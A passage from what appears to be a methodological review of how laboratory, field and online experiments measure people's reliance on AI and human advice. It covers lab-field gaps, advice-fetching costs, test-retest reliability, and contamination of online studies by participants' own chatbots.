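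List has since come to the laboratory's defence. In List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, he notes that the share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, and argues that field experiments can't replace them. He writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in everyday life as a sum:

$$\tau^{\text{lab}} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

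The four terms are the differences that arise because the participants aren't the people of interest ($S$), the environment is artificial ($E$), participants know that someone is studying them ($A$), and they agreed to take part ($P$). An online bandit game has all four. The Anthropic trial removed most of the first by recruiting trained analysts, but kept the others. To remove all four, a bank would have to vary the advice in its own app without telling customers about the study, which raises ethical questions that asking for consent would avoid. Even then, the result would apply only to that bank's customers at that time and to the version of the AI they used.

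List also cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues that randomly assigned thousands of people to different research designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effects varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. The margin of error from one design therefore greatly understates how much the result might differ in another.

### Which way the laboratory pushes reliance

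Quick feedback, clear payoffs and an adviser whose accuracy never changes all help people learn when to follow advice, so experiments with these features probably make people look better at judging an adviser than they are elsewhere. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback could barely tell a good adviser from a bad one. At work, an outcome may take years to appear, so people's reliance probably stays closer to their initial expectations. Enthusiasts would then rely on the adviser too much and sceptics too little.

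People may follow an adviser more than they would in a game if no payoff ever shows them which option was better. The analysts in the Anthropic trial got no such feedback. When an adviser's accuracy changes, people may go on trusting a system that has got worse, and those who gave up on an early version may never notice that it has improved. Experimenters also tend to make advisers err far more often than ordinary software does, so participants who see those errors probably rely on the adviser less than they would in everyday use.

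Low stakes can make people rely on advice more or less. When copying a chatbot's answer is easiest, small payments encourage copying. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice more often when they had money and feedback to motivate them. When following the advice takes work, as it did for the vending-machine workers, low stakes discourage it. The payments in most experiments may also vary too little to reveal an effect. In the studies that Levitt and List review, raising the sum from $10 to $40 had no perceptible effect on generosity, but raising it from $10 to $100 in another study halved the median share people gave away.

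A player in an experiment who follows bad advice loses points and harms only herself, while a doctor who does so can harm a patient and may have to explain the decision. Levitt and List's model suggests that responsibility to others and scrutiny make people more likely to do what their colleagues approve of. Reliance should therefore rise where a hospital expects its doctors to use the software, because following it protects them from blame, and fall where colleagues admire independent judgement, as may have happened among Zara's managers.

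Paid online samples probably raise reliance. Participants seldom have expertise in the task, and List's model predicts that people who expect to benefit from a treatment are more likely to sign up, so a study advertised as about AI may attract people who like using it. The pool of participants also changes over time. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, recruited 400 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, shortly after an influx of new workers had skewed its membership. They admitted only people who had joined before the influx and who met several other conditions, such as being English-speaking American citizens. These restrictions left about a sixth of the pool eligible.

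Participants turned dials to find the setting with the highest score, first alone and then with an AI controlling one of the dials. The best setting for each dial depended on the other. Some participants trusted the AI too much and did worse as a result, particularly when the game presented points as losses instead of gains. So the wording of a payoff can affect how much people rely on AI.

### Advice that people have to fetch

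In most experiments, participants see advice whether or not they want it. The City Manager Game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* separates how much weight people give to advice they see from whether they choose to seek it. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people forecast numbers such as applications to a city grant programme. They made a first forecast, could receive advice, and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from a city's "enterprise" AI, an outside "personal" AI or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

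When one source's advice appeared automatically, the researchers fitted the final forecast as a weighted average of the first forecast and the advice. The weight on the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human. Calculating the weight of advice for each person and then averaging gave the enterprise AI the lowest weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. The fitted weights depend more on rounds in which the first forecast was far from the advice. Because the order changes with the method, the data can't be used to rank the sources.

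When both AIs gave advice, the weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own first forecast. An experiment with a single adviser may therefore overstate that adviser's influence on someone who can also ask another. Levitt and List noted in 2007 that laboratory participants can't consult friends or experts.

In ten later rounds, players had to type a code before a time limit to see the personal AI's advice.

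| Code | Time limit | Tried to get the advice | Saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 characters | 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 characters | 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% |

Of the 69 players, 20 never saw the personal AI's advice in these rounds and three saw it every time. If those who fetched the advice gave it the same weight as when it appeared automatically, its average weight across all rounds would fall from 0.28 to about 0.14 with the short code and 0.07 with the long one. The drop would be smaller if the players who fetched the advice were also the ones who valued it most, which seems likely.

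The percentages mean little outside the game. The longer codes always came later, so tiredness or harder tasks may explain part of the decline, and typing a code against the clock is unlike opening a chatbot. But the experiment shows why the weight people give to displayed advice isn't enough to predict how much advice will influence people who have to ask for it.

The last part of the game tested a strategy for a company whose employees also consult an outside AI. If the outside AI's forecast was 40 too high, the enterprise AI's was 40 too low, so averaging the two gave the right answer. Players' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers could make the adjustment only because they knew the true outcomes, which a company would not know. Players also kept giving weight to their own first forecasts, so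 the two AIs' errors did not fully cancel.

### Would the same person do the same again?

Sessions that last minutes can't show whether reliance is a lasting trait or changes from day to day. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people in Basel play a version of the lottery game of Diaconescu and colleagues twice, two weeks apart. Each session had 153 rounds, with a pie chart showing the odds and a filmed human adviser whose reliability was high at first and then kept changing.

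They measured stability with the intraclass correlation. It is near 1 when people differ from one another and each person scores about the same both times, and near 0 when first scores don't predict second ones. By a common convention, values below 0.5 count as poor.

| Measure | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Choosing the colour with the better odds | 0.61 |
| Keeping the same approach to the advice after a win | 0.52 |
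| Share of rounds in which the player followed the advice | below 0.5 |
| Randomness of choices (model estimate) | 0.56 |
| All other model estimates | below or about 0.5 |
| Effect of the adviser's volatility on learning speed (lowest model estimate) | 0.04 |

The lowest figure, for the parameter $\kappa$, rose to 0.40 when Karvelis and colleagues left out four people who had an outsized effect on it. $\kappa$ represents the idea that people learn faster about an adviser who seems to be changing. The evidence that people in general learn this way can still be sound. In both sessions, players rated the adviser as more helpful when he was more helpful, and the model's estimates agreed with their ratings. But researchers can learn very little about a person from that person's $\kappa$ on one day.

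To find out why, Karvelis and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and fitted the model to their choices. The fitted $\kappa$ matched the true one poorly (0.44), even though simulated players don't vary from day to day, so the game itself is a poor measure of $\kappa$. The fitted background learning rate $\omega$ matched the true one almost perfectly (0.96) but was still unstable in real people. Their mood or motivation may have changed between sessions, though the study did not measure either.

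People took more advice in the second session but were no more accurate. Karvelis and colleagues suggest that players may have suspected a trick the first time and relaxed once they were familiar with the game. If the same happens with AI, single-session studies understate how much returning users rely on it. That is a guess from a small study with human advisers, in which participants played one session in a brain scanner and the other while wearing electrodes.

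Unstable measures also make it hard to predict behaviour at work from behaviour in a game. If reliance in the two settings has a true correlation of 0.6, but the reliability of each measure is only 0.45, the correlation that researchers observe will be about

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.45} = 0.27$$

Matching advisers to players' exploration styles, as Pandya and colleagues proposed, needs those styles to be more stable than this, because a style measured one day must still describe the player days later.

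Studies of exploration have had mixed results. The study of three bandit tasks and personality found that model-based exploration could be measured across tasks but was not linked to personality. Measures of bandit play also vary over time with how people feel. Karvelis and colleagues cite research that linked mood to how much weight players gave to uncertainty in a two-armed bandit, and linked stress and happiness to how fast they learned from losses. These effects were small, and in the mood study most of the variation within each person remained unexplained. Low agreement between two games can therefore mean either that people explore differently in each or that both games measure exploration poorly.

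### When participants bring their own AI

Online participants can now consult a chatbot without the experimenter knowing. In a study of reliance, this can give advice to the comparison group, which is supposed to have none. Suppose advice has a true influence of 20 percentage points, and participants' own chatbots give the same advice as the experimenter's, with the same influence. If 10% of the comparison group use one, the measured influence falls to 18 points. If 80% do, it falls to 4. Participants who secretly used AI after the experimenter's adviser was removed would also appear to have learned more than they did.

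Suspected AI use by survey participants varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones with 250 people in July and August 2025, recording keystrokes, pasting and changes of browser tab. They suspected AI use among fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions, and they looked only for AI help with written answers.

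Other evidence from text tasks also suggests that some online participants use AI to answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-assisted responses in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use*, asking workers not to use AI reduced its use but did not end it. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI help, only 315 of the 614 participants recruited on Prolific passed the attention and authenticity checks. The researchers suspect that automated agents were involved, though inattentive people also fail such checks. Discarding about half of a sample also leaves an unusual group of people.

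The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's authenticity checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and the tool may do less well against people who are trying to avoid detection than against chatbots run by researchers.

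Bandit tasks are probably safer than written questions for now, because a chatbot has no information about what is in the boxes and a player gains less by asking it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-heavy tasks at the highest risk, describes browser-based cognitive tasks as an emerging weak point, and rates supervised settings as safer. An agent that operates the browser could still play the whole game in a person's place. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four AI models attempt ten browser-based cognitive experiments, including a bandit, ten times each. Many sessions were not completed, and the completed ones reproduced some typical patterns of human behaviour but not others.

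An agent that finishes the task could still bias a study of advice. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested settled on one option early and stayed with it. Such agents would often match an adviser that kept recommending the same option, whether or not the advice influenced them.

Participants' use of their own AI can be part of how people normally respond rather than contamination, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when researchers should treat it that way. A participant who checks an adviser's answer with ChatGPT is doing what many people now do at work, which is also what the City Manager Game was meant to measure. Experimenters should allow and record this when studying how people decide in practice, but they have to prevent it if they want to know how people judge alone.

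### The designs compared

The table covers the four laboratory designs and the three kinds of evidence from outside the laboratory.

| Design | What the researcher controls | What the researcher observes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit task | Every payoff and the adviser's rule | Each choice and its regret, and delayed influence if some players get no advice | The effects of expertise, responsibility and slow or unclear outcomes |
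| Learning about an adviser | How often the adviser is right and when that changes | How trust follows the adviser's record | How people notice changes that nobody warned them about, and whether one person's result would recur |
| Sequential game | The rules, and so the value of every move in games small enough to solve | Which moves the advice changes, and what people keep after it ends | Behaviour when nobody can calculate the best move, and loss of skill over months |
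| Separate judgements | The cases and the adviser's errors | Switches to right and wrong advice | How often people would ask, and how often ordinary advice is wrong |
| Field trial | Who gets advice, or which option it favours | Choices by people with relevant experience or money at stake | Often the right answer, and whether the result holds in other workplaces |
| Workplace logs | Nothing | Large numbers of real decisions, sometimes over years | What people would have chosen without the advice, and how the options they rejected would have turned out |
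| Survey | The questions and the sample | Who asks for advice, what for, and what they think of it | Whether the advice changed any decision |
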